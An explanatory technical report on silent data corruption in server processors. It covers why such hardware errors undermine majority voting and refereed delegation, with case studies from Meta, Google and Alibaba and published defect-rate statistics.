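# Silent data corruption in processors as a source of shared error in delegated computation

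## What does a client assume when it hands a computation to several servers?

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result from computer hardware that triggers no error, crash or log entry. For example, a processor might multiply 2 by 3 and return 5, and the program would carry on with the 5. This example comes from *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), which reported hundreds of processors that caused SDC in the data centres of Facebook (now Meta). Google described the same problem that year. According to *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), operators of large data centres generally attribute SDC to flaws from chip manufacturing.

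In delegated computation, a client with little computing power sends a program and its input to somebody else's machine and gets an output back. Clients often protect themselves by sending the same job to several machines. Cryptographers have proved that this works under a certain assumption about the machines, but a faulty processor can violate that assumption.

In this report, a chip is one piece of silicon. A modern processor chip contains many cores, each executing instructions independently. A server is a machine that carries out a computation for a client. Replicas are servers, or copies of an AI model, that all receive the same computation.

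The client cannot simply redo the work to check it. In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg give the example of a graduate student who rents a hundred computers for twelve hours, for under $200, to analyse genome data. The student cannot see how the provider runs the job, and has little chance of detecting a misconfiguration, a corrupted file, a hardware fault or cheating. A server could attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, but according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), producing one costs at least 10,000 times as much as running the program. Paying two or three servers to run the program and comparing their answers is far cheaper.

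### Majority voting

The simplest way to use several servers is to accept the answer that more than half of them return. With *n* servers, the majority answer is correct as long as fewer than *n*/2 are wrong. Tolerating *f* faulty servers therefore takes 2*f* + 1 servers, so three servers tolerate one faulty server and five tolerate two. Two servers tolerate none, because if they disagree, the client learns that at least one is wrong but cannot tell which.

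Voting is simple for the client, which only compares outputs and doesn't inspect the computation. But the client has to make an assumption about most of the servers it uses. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich reject voting for this reason in *VerSum*, a system that lets lightweight clients outsource computations over the whole Bitcoin transaction log. They want the client to get the correct result even if every server returns a different one.

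### Refereed delegation

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a protocol in which the client can determine the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) credits the underlying model to Feige and co-authors, who in 1988 and 1997 studied a weak verifier facing competing provers, one of them honest. The journal version of the 2011 paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), covers any efficiently computable function and includes Quin, a prototype that handles ordinary Windows programs. One of the 2013 paper's protocols is now in commercial use, according to *Refereed Learning*, in an application where the servers compete and the protocol gives them an incentive to be truthful.

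The protocol treats a computation as a chain of states. A state is the contents of the machine's registers and memory at one moment, and each step of the program turns one state into the next. In the notation of *BoLD* (2024), a dispute protocol for blockchains, all parties accept a starting state S₀ and a function F that produces each state from the one before. If two servers start from S₀ and finish with different outputs, there must be a step before which their states are the same and after which they differ.

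A referee with little computing power, often the client itself, has to find that step. It cannot hold whole states, which may run to gigabytes, so the servers send it hashes instead. A collision-resistant hash function turns data of any size into a short string (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice), and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string. A server that sends the hash of a state has therefore committed to that state, because it cannot later produce a different one with the same hash.

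Quin builds the hash of a state as a Merkle tree. The server hashes each small block of memory, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. A server can then prove what a single block contained by sending the block and one hash per level, about thirty hashes for a memory of a billion blocks. The referee needs this proof at the end.

The referee uses a binary search, which van den Hooff and colleagues describe. For a computation of *n* steps, the referee asks both servers to commit to their state after *n*/2 steps by sending a hash of it. If the hashes match, the servers diverged in the second half, and the referee next asks for the state after 3*n*/4 steps. If the hashes differ, it asks for the state after *n*/4 steps. Each round halves the interval between a state on which the servers agree and a later one on which they disagree.

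In a computation of a billion steps, suppose server A computes correctly throughout, but server B's processor gets 5 for 2 × 3 at step 700,000,000. The servers' hashes match after 500 million steps, differ after 750 million, and match after 625 million and 687.5 million. Each comparison halves the range that contains the first disagreement, so thirty rounds are enough to narrow a billion steps to one, since 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824. The referee receives about sixty hashes, less than two kilobytes, which show that the servers agree on the state after step 699,999,999 and disagree on the next one.

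The referee then obtains the few registers and memory blocks that step 700,000,000 reads, along with the tree hashes that tie them to the agreed state. It does the multiplication, gets 6, rules against server B and accepts A's output. The servers do more work, because each has to store snapshots along the way or re-run parts of the job to answer the referee. The referee executes only this one step and checks none of A's other 999,999,999.

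### The one-honest-server assumption

To trust A's output, the client assumes that, for the program and input at hand, at least one of the servers it consults executes every step exactly as the program specifies and answers the referee as the protocol prescribes. The client does not have to know which server this is. The others may be wrong in any way, and van den Hooff and colleagues even allow them to work together against the client.

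Suppose the premise fails because A also made an error, at step 800,000,000. The search would still have ended at step 700,000,000, where A is right and B is wrong, and the client would have accepted A's incorrect output. Arun and colleagues, who adapt the protocol to neural networks, acknowledge that if all *k* servers are wrong, the referee exposes *k* − 1 of them and accepts the wrong output of the one that remains.

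The referee in *Verde* first compares the hashes of the servers' final states. If they are all equal, it reports no dispute and stops without a search. This relies on the premise that at least one server computed correctly, in which case the answer they share must be correct. But if two servers both get 5 for 2 × 3, and make no other error, they end in the same wrong state, and the client accepts it without the referee executing any steps.

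For three servers, the cases with at least one wrong answer come out like this (leaving aside a three-way failure in which only two of the wrong answers match):

| Answers from three servers | Majority vote | Refereed delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong | Right | Right |
| One right, two wrong in different ways | No majority | Right |
| One right, two wrong in the same way | Wrong | Right |
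| All wrong, in different ways | No majority | Wrong |
| All wrong, in the same way | Wrong | Wrong, without a dispute |

Refereed delegation is better than majority voting as long as one server is right. When all three servers are wrong in different ways, majority voting is safer, because the client sees three different answers and knows not to use any of them. Neither method helps when all three make the same mistake, and how likely that is depends on what the servers have in common.

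The theorem also assumes that the referee executes its one step correctly. This is a small assumption, though the referee also runs on a chip. A larger assumption is bitwise determinism, which means that the same input gives exactly the same bits on every healthy machine. This is easy to achieve with whole-number arithmetic but harder with fractions. A computer stores a number with a fraction in a binary form of scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. It rounds whatever does not fit, so many everyday fractions, such as 0.1, are stored as close approximations.

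Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different hardware often adds in different orders, as Arun and colleagues point out, so two healthy servers can disagree and start a dispute even though neither has made a mistake. Their remedy is to use the same order of operations on all hardware.

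### How a hardware failure looks to the client

Hardware failures threaten the premise in different ways. If a server crashes or hangs, the client gets no answer and can turn to another server. In a textbook, Sarangi calls a failure fail-stop when the component checks itself and stops operating if its output is wrong. In a Byzantine failure, by contrast, a component sends out wrong results, often maliciously. A chip with SDC does the same without malice. In the Google paper *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju (2021) argues that most system software implicitly relies on processor cores being fail-stop, and calls cores that are not fail-stop "mercurial".

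A reported error is also manageable. Computer memory often has an error-correcting code, a few extra bits that let the hardware detect when a stored bit has changed and usually restore it. If the hardware can't restore the bit, it reports an error, and the operator can discard the result and run the job again. But Dixit and colleagues note that many data paths in a data-centre processor lack comparable protection, and that the blocks that do the computing have very little error correction.

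People often confuse radiation with SDC, which is one of its possible effects. A neutron from a cosmic ray, or an alpha particle from the chip's own packaging, can leave enough charge in a circuit to flip a bit. If nothing catches the flip and it reaches the output, the result is an SDC. Vavelidou and colleagues avoid the confusion by separating the fault (the physical cause) from its symptom, which may be a crash, a hang, an SDC or nothing at all, for instance when the program multiplies the wrong value by zero. Radiation differs from other causes in that it leaves the chip undamaged, so the same program will normally give the right answer on a second run. A particle is also very unlikely to hit a second server in the same place at the same step, so comparing replicas works very well against these errors.

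Permanent faults stay in the hardware. They include manufacturing defects, which differ from chip to chip; wear from long use; and design bugs, which affect most or all chips of the same design. Earlier research on silent errors had concentrated on radiation and artificially injected faults, whereas Dixit and colleagues reported errors that they could reproduce.

### Why a well-meaning operator may not run an honest server

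Their main case began with files that went missing after decompression. The engineers traced the loss to a single machine whose logs and health monitoring showed nothing wrong. Core 59 of that machine always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but it correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵².

Cryptographers call a server honest if each state in its execution follows from the one before by the function F, and dishonest if any state does not. The word "honest" is a little misleading here, because the proof does not depend on why a state deviates. If a client had delegated a job that needed 1.1⁵³ and the job had run on core 59, Facebook's machine would have been a dishonest server in the theorem's sense, even though nobody at Facebook was trying to deceive anyone. The same machine would have been an honest server for a job that never triggered the flaw.

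The theorem still holds when a chip is defective, because a referee handles a defective chip exactly as it handles a cheat, and one healthy server on the other side is enough. But the usual reasons for assuming that at least one server is correct are mostly about people. Van den Hooff and colleagues have the client assume that all the operators are honest, since there is no point in talking to dishonest ones, and spread the job over independent servers in case an attacker takes one over. In *BoLD*, the parties back their claims with a deposit of money. A deposit gives an operator a reason not to lie, and perhaps a reason to test its hardware more often. It does nothing about an error the operator has not noticed, because an operator whose logs show no faults would stake the money on a wrong answer in good faith.

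Walfish and Blumberg raise the same doubt about replication in general. Replication assumes that failures are uncorrelated, and they question that assumption for cloud computing, where machines often have the same hardware and software. The doubt remains even when the servers have different owners, because two companies that have never dealt with each other can buy the same model of processor and install the same numerical library.

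## What goes wrong inside a defective chip?

Manufacturers test every server processor before they sell it, and a defective chip that passes these tests is called a test escape. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google first noticed trouble from test escapes in 2016 or 2017, and that Google's engineers still cannot explain many of them.

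A processor computes with logic gates, small groups of transistors that combine bits, and stores the results in flip-flops, which hold one bit each. At each tick of the processor's clock, the flip-flops store whatever values have reached them. The gates then have until the next tick to produce new values, which is a third of a nanosecond on a 3-gigahertz chip. Vavelidou and colleagues define a hardware error as a wrong bit in a flip-flop.

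### Circuits that barely meet their timing

Some flaws break a circuit, for instance by holding a wire permanently at 0. Factory tests often catch these because they spoil so many computations. A flaw that only slows a circuit is harder to catch. For example, a metal contact with slightly more electrical resistance than the designers intended can delay a signal. The result is still right if the signal arrives before the clock tick, but if it arrives afterward, the flip-flop stores a stale value and the processor keeps computing with it.

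In Semiconductor Engineering's *Why silent data errors are so hard to find*, Adam Cron of the chip-design software company Synopsys thinks it very possible that silent errors come from defects in circuits where signals already arrived with little time to spare. Slight heating, a brief drop in the supply voltage or some extra resistance would then be enough to make a signal late. Janusz Rajski of Siemens EDA points to the shape of modern transistors, in which current can flow through several thin upright fins. If one fin is defective, the transistor still switches, but less well. A defect in an older, flat transistor was more likely to cause an obvious failure.

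Engineers call such a flaw a marginal defect. A chip with one fails at some combinations of voltage, temperature and clock frequency within its specified range and works at others. An unnamed industry source told Semiconductor Engineering that the makers of a 5-nanometre data-centre chip had tested returned units across a range of all three conditions, and that the vast majority failed at specific points. This fits the explanation well, but it is one source describing one product, and Mitra and colleagues still call marginal defects a hypothesis.

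Google has limited evidence about what goes wrong inside defective chips because diagnosis is expensive. It sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it finds back to the vendors for detailed analysis, choosing those that look most instructive. The vendors could not make 36% of these chips fail. Some of those may have had a design bug instead of a manufacturing defect, and others were probably healthy chips sent back because Google could not tell which chip in a group was faulty. Another 28% had defects that the vendor's tests did not cover, and for 18% the vendor managed to write a test that did. A further 29% failed tests that they had once passed, and the remaining 7% were damaged on the way to the vendor. Because Google chose which chips to send, these shares may not hold for defective chips in general.

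A factory cannot test every operation on every input under every operating condition. A circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers has 2³² possible pairs of inputs, which take about four seconds to test at a billion additions per second. For two 64-bit numbers there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, and testing them at the same rate would take around 10²² years. That test would also cover only one operation, at one temperature, voltage and clock speed.

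### Early-life failure and wear

The chips that failed tests they had once passed are examples of early-life failure. Such a chip leaves the factory with a weakness too slight to cause errors, but the weakness grows with use. Vavelidou and colleagues say these failures begin a few weeks to a few months after deployment. Manufacturers try to trigger them before sale by running chips at raised voltage and temperature, a procedure called burn-in, but Mitra and colleagues find that a significant fraction of test escapes are still early-life failures.

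Healthy transistors also wear out. Years of voltage and current gradually change their electrical properties and slow them down, so designers leave spare time and voltage in each circuit. Meta (2025) uses the term "wear out" for devices that start failing computational checks after months of use. Mitra and colleagues would probably class many of these as early-life failures, since months is far short of a chip's expected lifetime, and they do not expect ordinary ageing to be the cause. The defective servers that Vavelidou and colleagues studied were of many different ages, which also counts against ageing as the only explanation. Whatever the cause, a server that computed correctly when installed may later stop doing so.

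### Why the error comes and goes

A permanent flaw can cause errors only some of the time. Vavelidou and colleagues show this by fixing one control signal "on" in a simulated processor. The signal marks the next instruction's first input as ready. Their program loaded two numbers from memory and then multiplied them twice, using the same instruction. Because the signal was on, the first multiplication started before the load had finished, used a leftover zero, and gave the wrong product. By the time the second one started, the right number had arrived, and the product was correct.

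Whether a defect causes errors can depend on temperature. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) closely examines 27 faulty processors from more than a million tested by the cloud provider Alibaba. On six of the 27, errors per minute grew exponentially with temperature. One processor, which idled at about 45°C, failed a certain test only above 59°C, well within the normal working range. Days of testing below that temperature produced no errors.

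Heat caused some confusing symptoms. One core made mistakes only when the other cores on its chip were busy. They did not share the defective part, but their activity heated it up. Another processor failed test Y only if test X had run first, because X left the chip hot. On a third, errors became rarer after an update that left the tests unchanged but made the testing software more efficient, so it produced less heat.

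Researchers disagree about which features of a program trigger errors in a defective chip. Wang and colleagues found that the tests that failed used the defective instruction several orders of magnitude more often than the tests that passed. They also saw more errors when they made the processor busier while keeping its temperature nearly constant. Vavelidou and colleagues checked whether frequent use explained the failures on 22 servers, each exposed by only one of their test programs. In 13 of the 22 cases, some other program used the failing instruction more often and still ran without an error. They argue that the instructions just before the failing one matter most, because they set the processor's internal state when it runs. A failing instruction often gave correct results at more than 99% of the places where it appeared in a program.

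Both could be partly right, since running an instruction more often gives the fault more chances to appear. But Vavelidou and colleagues have better evidence on this point, because they analysed 100 defective servers and checked individual instructions as they ran. Wang and colleagues mostly had to infer which instruction was responsible from how often it appeared in failing tests.

Repeating an instruction with the same operands, the numbers it works on, is often not enough to reproduce an error. Vavelidou and colleagues took instructions that had failed, together with the operands they had failed on, and ran each one in a loop for 100 hours on every core. Only one server made the error again, in a multiplication of 80-bit floating-point numbers. One other server failed when the researchers also ran a short block of surrounding instructions. The rest needed longer stretches of the original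 program, and sometimes all of it.

Running a job twice on the same server is therefore a weak test for a client. Different answers show that something is wrong, but matching answers may only mean that the chip was cool both times or made the same mistake twice.

### Meta's missing database rows

The faulty core at Facebook produced repeatable errors, which is partly why engineers could identify it. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes how the error spread. Facebook stores many files compressed and decompresses them on request. Before decompressing a file, the program calculates its size and skips the file if the size is zero. On the faulty core, the calculation sometimes returned zero for a file that had contents, so the program treated the file as empty and wrote nothing to the output database.

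The program reported no error at that point. The problem first appeared when an application that kept its own list of the compressed files could no longer recover some of them. The system that ran queries over the database then reported data loss. The engineers had to trace the failure back from the missing data, and it appeared only occasionally because the system spread the same job over a cluster of machines, only one of which had the bad core.

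The engineers first reduced the problem from a query over many machines to a job on a single machine, which still failed only now and then. The job used several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, often on different cores. When they cut it down to one thread, it failed on core 59 every time for certain data values and never for others.

The calculation that failed was a power. The program called a standard function, `math.pow` in the programming language Scala, and kept the whole-number part of the result. Meta lists several of the core's wrong answers, shown here with the sound result for 1.1⁵²:

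| Calculation (whole-number part) | Correct answer | Core 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |
| 1.1⁻³ | 0 | 1 |

The errors have no obvious pattern. Some results are too small and others too large. For example, 1.1¹⁰⁷ comes out about 22% too high, an error that a person glancing at the output might well miss. As a result, some of the database's files were missing, and others had the wrong size or were cut short.

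Knowing which calculation went wrong did not reveal which instruction had failed. Scala programs run on the Java virtual machine, which generates the processor's instructions while the program is running, so the source code does not show what the core executed. Dixit and colleagues eventually cut about 430,000 lines of code down to a 60-line reproducer, a program that still triggered the error. When Meta added it to its regular checks, more machines failed it.

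A second server with a healthy chip would have returned 156 where core 59 returned 0, so comparing the two results would have revealed the error at once. But Facebook had no reason to run every decompression twice.

Many silent errors are much smaller than these. Wang and colleagues found that 99.9% of the errors in 64-bit floating-point results changed the value by less than 0.02%, because most of the flipped bits were in the less significant digits. In 32-bit whole numbers, 40.2% of the errors changed the value by more than 100%. Checking only whether an answer looks plausible would miss nearly all of the floating-point errors. Comparing the answer bit by bit with another server's catches both kinds, provided that the other server is right and that healthy machines agree exactly.

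### Google's cases, and what a second server would have seen

Google's engineers found some of their faulty cores after a harmless library update made servers use rare instructions more often. They could reproduce only a few of the errors reliably. *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues, describes one core that made a consistent mistake in AES, the most widely used encryption method. If that core encrypted a text and then decrypted it, the original came back, because the second mistake undid the first. Decrypting the text on any other core produced gibberish.

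Comparing the faulty core's output with a second server's would have revealed the error, as long as both encrypted the same text with the same key and the same random starting value. A self-test might well have missed it, since one common check for bad chips is to encrypt something and decrypt it again on the same core, and this core would have passed. Data that the core encrypted would seem fine until somebody moved it to another machine or retired the core, and by then the unencrypted original might be gone.

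Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) describes how the data-security company's engineers spent more than a year investigating decryption failures in its storage software. The cause was one instruction, PCLMULQDQ, which sometimes returned a wrong answer on one cloud machine. The instruction multiplies binary numbers without carrying digits, and encryption software uses it to compute a tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. In this case the software did raise an alarm, but it reported a damaged message and gave no sign that the chip was defective. Checking the same message on a healthy server would have given a different result.

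In another of Google's cases, a faulty core corrupted a database index, the structure a database uses to find records quickly. Some queries then returned right or wrong answers depending on which replica served them. A database normally sends each query to just one replica, so nothing compared the answers. A client that sent such a query to both a corrupted and an intact replica would have noticed the difference, but would have had more trouble finding out which answer was right. Refereed delegation starts from a state that both servers accept, and these two held different indexes. The client would have had to go back to the underlying records and have both servers rebuild the index from them.

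Google also lost live data when an error affected garbage collection, the routine deletion of unused data, in a storage system. A second server could have prevented the loss by making its own list of what to delete, if the system had compared the two lists before deleting anything. Comparing them afterwards would have revealed the mistake, but the data could have been recovered only if another copy had survived.

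In the remaining cases, some cores repeatedly flipped the same bit position in pieces of text. Comparison with a healthy second server would have exposed these errors, which the engineers thought were unlikely to come from a programming mistake. Other cores corrupted the operating system's data and caused crashes, which a client notices without any comparison. A third group broke locks, which stop two threads from changing the same data at once. A comparison is harder to interpret here, because programs with many threads can produce different results on two healthy machines if their threads run in a different order.

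Google's and Facebook's 2021 papers are both about CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run operating systems and ordinary programs, so they aren't evidence about GPUs or other chips built for machine learning. Google has since reported defective chips that passed manufacturing tests in all the types of computing chip it uses, including machine-learning accelerators.

### Why error-correcting memory does not help

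Memory is easy to check because data should come out exactly as it went in. With an error-correcting code, the hardware computes check bits when the processor writes a number and again when it reads the number back. If a stored bit has flipped in between, the two sets of check bits differ.

Arithmetic produces a new number, so there is nothing to compare the result with. If a core computes 2 × 3 as 5, the memory stores the 5 with correct check bits and returns it unchanged whenever the program reads it. The hashes in refereed delegation have the same limit, since the hash of a state containing the wrong 5 doesn't reveal the mistake until the referee compares it with another server's hash.

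Whether a defect causes silent errors depends largely on where it is in the chip. David Lerner of Intel told Semiconductor Engineering that silent errors generally come from the same kinds of defects as errors that the hardware reports. The hardware usually reports errors caused by a flaw in a part of the chip with check bits, but it may not report those caused by a similar flaw in an unprotected multiplier.

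Software checksums can also fail because a processor has to compute them. Alibaba's engineers spent weeks investigating a storage application that kept reporting damaged user data before they found a processor that intermittently miscalculated checksums.

Hardware can check some arithmetic using remainders. To check 2 × 3, a small extra circuit divides each input by 3, keeps the remainders 2 and 0, and multiplies them to get 0. The correct product, 6, also leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3. A wrong answer of 5 leaves remainder 2, so the circuit would report an error, but it would miss a wrong answer of 9, which leaves remainder 0. Some processors have checks like this in their arithmetic units. A more thorough method is to build each circuit twice and compare the outputs. According to Mitra and colleagues, this more than doubles the area and energy of every block it protects, which they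 consider too much for ordinary data-centre chips.

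## How common are defective chips, and how often do they err?

Chip makers aim for 100 defective chips per million in commercial products and close to zero in cars, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today. Mitra and colleagues report that the industry expects 100 to 500 ordinary computing chips per million, or fewer, to prove defective over their lifetime. Yet Google replaces about 5,000 chips per million because of test escapes, which are defects that the manufacturer's tests missed. It estimates that about 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, while the rest fail in other ways, such as by crashing.

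### Alibaba's million processors

Alibaba has published the most detailed count. Starting in January 2021, Wang and colleagues tested more than a million CPUs in 28 data centres over 32 months. They found that 3.61 in every 10,000, or about one in 2,770, caused silent data corruption. All the CPUs came from a single manufacturer, which also supplied the 633 test programs. Some of these programs repeat one instruction in a loop, while others call library functions or imitate parts of an application. The manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor that the study reports.

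Alibaba tested at four stages:

| Stage | Defective CPUs found per million |
|---|---|
| Delivery from the factory | 77.6 |
| Delivery to the data centre | 18.0 |
| Reinstallation of the system software | 230.6 |
| Regular tests during production | 34.8 |
| Total | 361.0 |

Wang and colleagues report that the first three stages, which they call "pre-production", caught 90% of the faulty processors. In a 2024 extension of the study, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe one of these stages, reinstallation, as a test that takes place after deployment. They think it found the most faults because it can catch chips that have deteriorated in use, and because it has more resources than tests on busy machines. If reinstallation counts as a test after deployment, only about a quarter of the defective chips failed a test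 before deployment.

The extension also reports how old 80 faulty processors were when Alibaba identified them. Of the faults that appeared after deployment, 94% appeared within three years. Alibaba's processors do most of their work in their first three years and are retired after about five, so this doesn't show that older chips are safer.

The rate of defective chips depended on the chip's design. Across nine designs it ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, a 113-fold difference, and newer designs did no better than older ones. Alibaba had tested hundreds of thousands of processors of each design. In a sample of 500,000, the lowest rate would mean about four defective chips and the highest about 465, so the lowest rate is imprecise, but chance can't explain the gap between them. A client who sends a job to two servers with the same processor design may therefore get two chips with an unusually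 high risk of defects.

About half of the faulty processors had only one defective core, while in the rest every core was affected. Some of these had a flaw in a shared part, such as a cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. But in two 16-core processors, every core had a fault in its own copy of the same part. The cores failed the same tests, though some failed several orders of magnitude more often than others. Google had reported that chips rarely had more than one defective core, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their tests are better at finding faults in the coordination between cores. A provider that runs two replicas of a job on different cores of one chip protects the client much less than one that runs them on separate chips.

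### One in a thousand at Google and Meta

Google's estimate covers 11 computing platforms from several vendors. Mitra and colleagues group them into four generations:

| Generation | SDC-causing chips per million on each platform |
|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 318; 1,175; 653 |
| 2 | 1,097; 794; 1,605 |
| 3 | 1,096; 495; 345; 1,857 |
| 4 (newest) | 625 |

The highest rate is almost six times the lowest, and there is no clear trend. Chips on the older platforms have had longer to fail, so the newest platform's 625 may still rise. Google's tests have also improved over the years, and may be less thorough for some platforms than for others. Mitra and colleagues regard all these numbers as lower bounds.

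*Veritas*, a joint study by the University of Athens and Meta (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar overall figure of one defective CPU in a thousand. It draws on six years of tests and production incidents across hundreds of thousands of CPUs. Meta keeps the exact rate for each design confidential, but the study gives relative rates for four of them. The best design had a defect rate 67% that of the worst, a much smaller gap than at Alibaba. One reason may be that the researchers chose designs that Meta had in large numbers.

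Meta's researchers published two more studies in 2026. *PinDrop* (Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) examines SDC across a large fleet. Vavelidou and colleagues cite it as evidence that one defective chip can fail several families of tests, and report that it recommends continuous testing with many complex programs. *SEVI* (Mei, Varshini and colleagues, 2026) concerns vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Its researchers started with more than 2,500 suspect servers and analysed 18 that failed. These figures do not give a defect rate for the fleet, because the servers were already under suspicion.

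### Why the counts differ

Alibaba's rate of defective chips is about a third of Google's and Meta's, but the companies counted in different ways, so this doesn't mean that Alibaba bought better chips.

The number of defective chips found depends heavily on the test. Vavelidou and colleagues ran the same programs with two kinds of checks on Google's suspect servers. Ordinary checks of the programs' final outputs found 64 defective servers. Checks that repeated individual instructions and compared the results found 89, but missed six that the ordinary checks had caught. The researchers also tested 20 servers that had already failed a test by Google or the CPU's maker. Six of these passed every test in the new study, despite more than 2,000 hours of testing per server. Tests can miss defective GPUs too. In *SDCs in the Wild*, ByteDance reports that standard synthetic tests missed over 60% of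 its defective devices.

Alibaba may have missed more defective chips because its tests came from the chips' manufacturer, and a chip that has passed similar tests at the factory will often pass them again. The 2024 extension gives this as a reason why Alibaba found relatively few faults at delivery, and Mitra and colleagues also warn that vendors and data-centre operators sometimes use tests that are too alike. In one part of Alibaba's fleet, with tens of thousands of CPUs, 560 of the 633 test programs never found an error. Alibaba's engineers also found faulty processors that all 633 programs missed. Some of these processors failed only when several threads competed in complicated ways.

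The reported rates also depend on how each company defines a defective chip. Alibaba reports only processors whose defects the manufacturer confirmed. Google counts a chip if its engineers have found a test or application that produces wrong output on it, and Meta counts any device that corrupts data even once. Google's rate would probably have been lower if it had required the manufacturer's confirmation, since its vendors often failed to reproduce the faults.

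Published figures do not all use the same units. In 2021 Google reported a few defective cores per several thousand machines. Converting this to a rate per chip requires knowing how many processors each machine had and how the defective cores were spread among them.

Time in service also affects the totals. All three companies report the share of chips they have found defective so far, not the share that fails each year. A fleet of older machines has had more time to accumulate early-life failures, and a company that has tested for longer has had more chances to notice them.

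Finally, the totals include chips that never ran a customer's job. Alibaba's 361 per million includes about 96 that failed at delivery. Google's total also includes chips that it rejected before deployment, although it catches most of its defective machines later. One in a thousand is a reasonable rough figure for how often manufacturers supply a chip that causes SDC. The chance that a client's server has one could be lower, because operators remove chips that fail tests, or higher, because the totals leave out defective chips that nobody has found.

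### What the defective chips get wrong

Alibaba returned most of its faulty processors to the manufacturer but kept 27 for closer study. Nineteen of them made mistakes in calculations. The other eight failed to keep data consistent between threads. Some of these let a core go on using an old copy of a number in its cache after another core had changed the number. Others failed at transactional memory, which is meant to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. No processor had both kinds of fault. The distinction matters for testing because only programs with several threads can reveal consistency faults.

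Wang and colleagues found calculation errors in every data type they tested, but floating-point errors appeared on more of the faulty processors than errors in any other type. Meta found a similar pattern using tests that each stress one kind of circuit. Chatzopoulos and colleagues report that vector circuits produced hundreds to thousands of times as many SDCs as the circuits that add whole numbers.

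This doesn't necessarily mean that vector circuits have more flaws. Programs use whole-number addition to work out where data is in memory and how many times to repeat a loop, so a mistake there is likely to crash the program. A wrong product in a matrix multiplication usually just ends up in the answer. Chatzopoulos and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating about 225,000 faulty chips, each with one logic gate stuck at 0 or 1. Faults in the whole-number adders often led to crashes, while faults in the vector circuits were much more likely to corrupt the output. Real flaws are often less persistent than a stuck gate, so the simulation is better evidence for which circuits cause SDC than for how often they do.

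Many defective chips cause both crashes and SDC. Alibaba's 2024 extension raised the number of closely studied processors to 30. One of them produced 7,205 errors, 16% of which were crashes. Crashes make a defective chip easier to notice, but the chip may corrupt some results before it first crashes.

Researchers disagree about whether these results show which circuit is defective. *SEVI* attributes the errors to the vector multiplier. Vavelidou and colleagues object that its tests checked only vector instructions and so could not have detected errors in others. In their study, 46 servers made errors in vector instructions, and 31 of these also made errors in other kinds of instruction. The flaw could be in a part that several kinds of instruction use, or in a neighbouring circuit. Their objection is convincing because no test that only runs programs can show where in the chip an error began.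 But they agree that most errors appear in vector and floating-point instructions, which accounted for 93% of the errors they recorded. That share may partly reflect how the suspect servers were selected, because Google's earlier tests, which helped select them, often concentrate on arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues compared each wrong result with the right one and found that, on a given processor and test, the errors often hit the same bit positions even when the inputs were completely different. They called a set of positions a pattern if it accounted for more than 5% of the errors in one test on one processor. In 59% of the combinations of test and processor that they show, more than half of the errors fell into such patterns. Usually a single bit flipped, though some patterns involved two or more. Flips from 0 to 1 were about as common as flips from 1 to 0.

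Older models of hardware errors, developed for radiation, often assume that every bit is equally likely to flip and that flips are independent. In *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, Wang and Zhang argue that unrealistic assumptions help explain why many existing protections work poorly. A method that performs well against random simulated flips may do worse against a real chip that keeps flipping the same bits.

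In two of Alibaba's processors, which had the same design, researchers suspected the instruction that calculates an arctangent. Every test that used the instruction produced errors, and every other test passed. When both processors ran the same test, the flipped bits had similar distributions, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of a general weakness in the design. Two chips with separate defects can therefore fail on the same instruction in a similar way, which is especially relevant to a client who compares servers. But the similarity was over hundreds of errors, and it doesn't show that the two chips would return the same wrong answer to the same calculation.

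### How often a defective chip errs

Google ran many test programs on chips known to cause silent data corruption, from two of its CPU platforms. Mitra and colleagues report a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or roughly one per 1,220 chip-hours. That is about one every 51 days of continuous checking on a single chip.

Google also measured defective machine-learning accelerators running real training jobs. It inserted checks into thousands of jobs, covering 1% of their running time, and found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one per roughly 1,090 hours. The error rates in the test programs were therefore not much higher than those in practice. A company needs many chips to measure such rates, because with checks on only 1% of the running time, a single accelerator with the median rate would show one error about every 12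 years on average.

The average error rate among defective chips is higher than the median, because some chips err far more often than the rest. Suppose that 99 defective chips each make one error every 1,220 hours, and another makes 100 errors a minute. The median is one error per 1,220 hours, but the average is about one per minute, and almost all of the errors come from a single chip.

Defective chips differ widely in how often they err. Vavelidou and colleagues recorded 20.1 billion failing inputs for one vector multiplication instruction on one server, while another server failed on only one input in all their runs of the same test programs. In production at Alibaba, one faulty processor caused a service to wrongly report invalid data 26 times in about four and a half hours.

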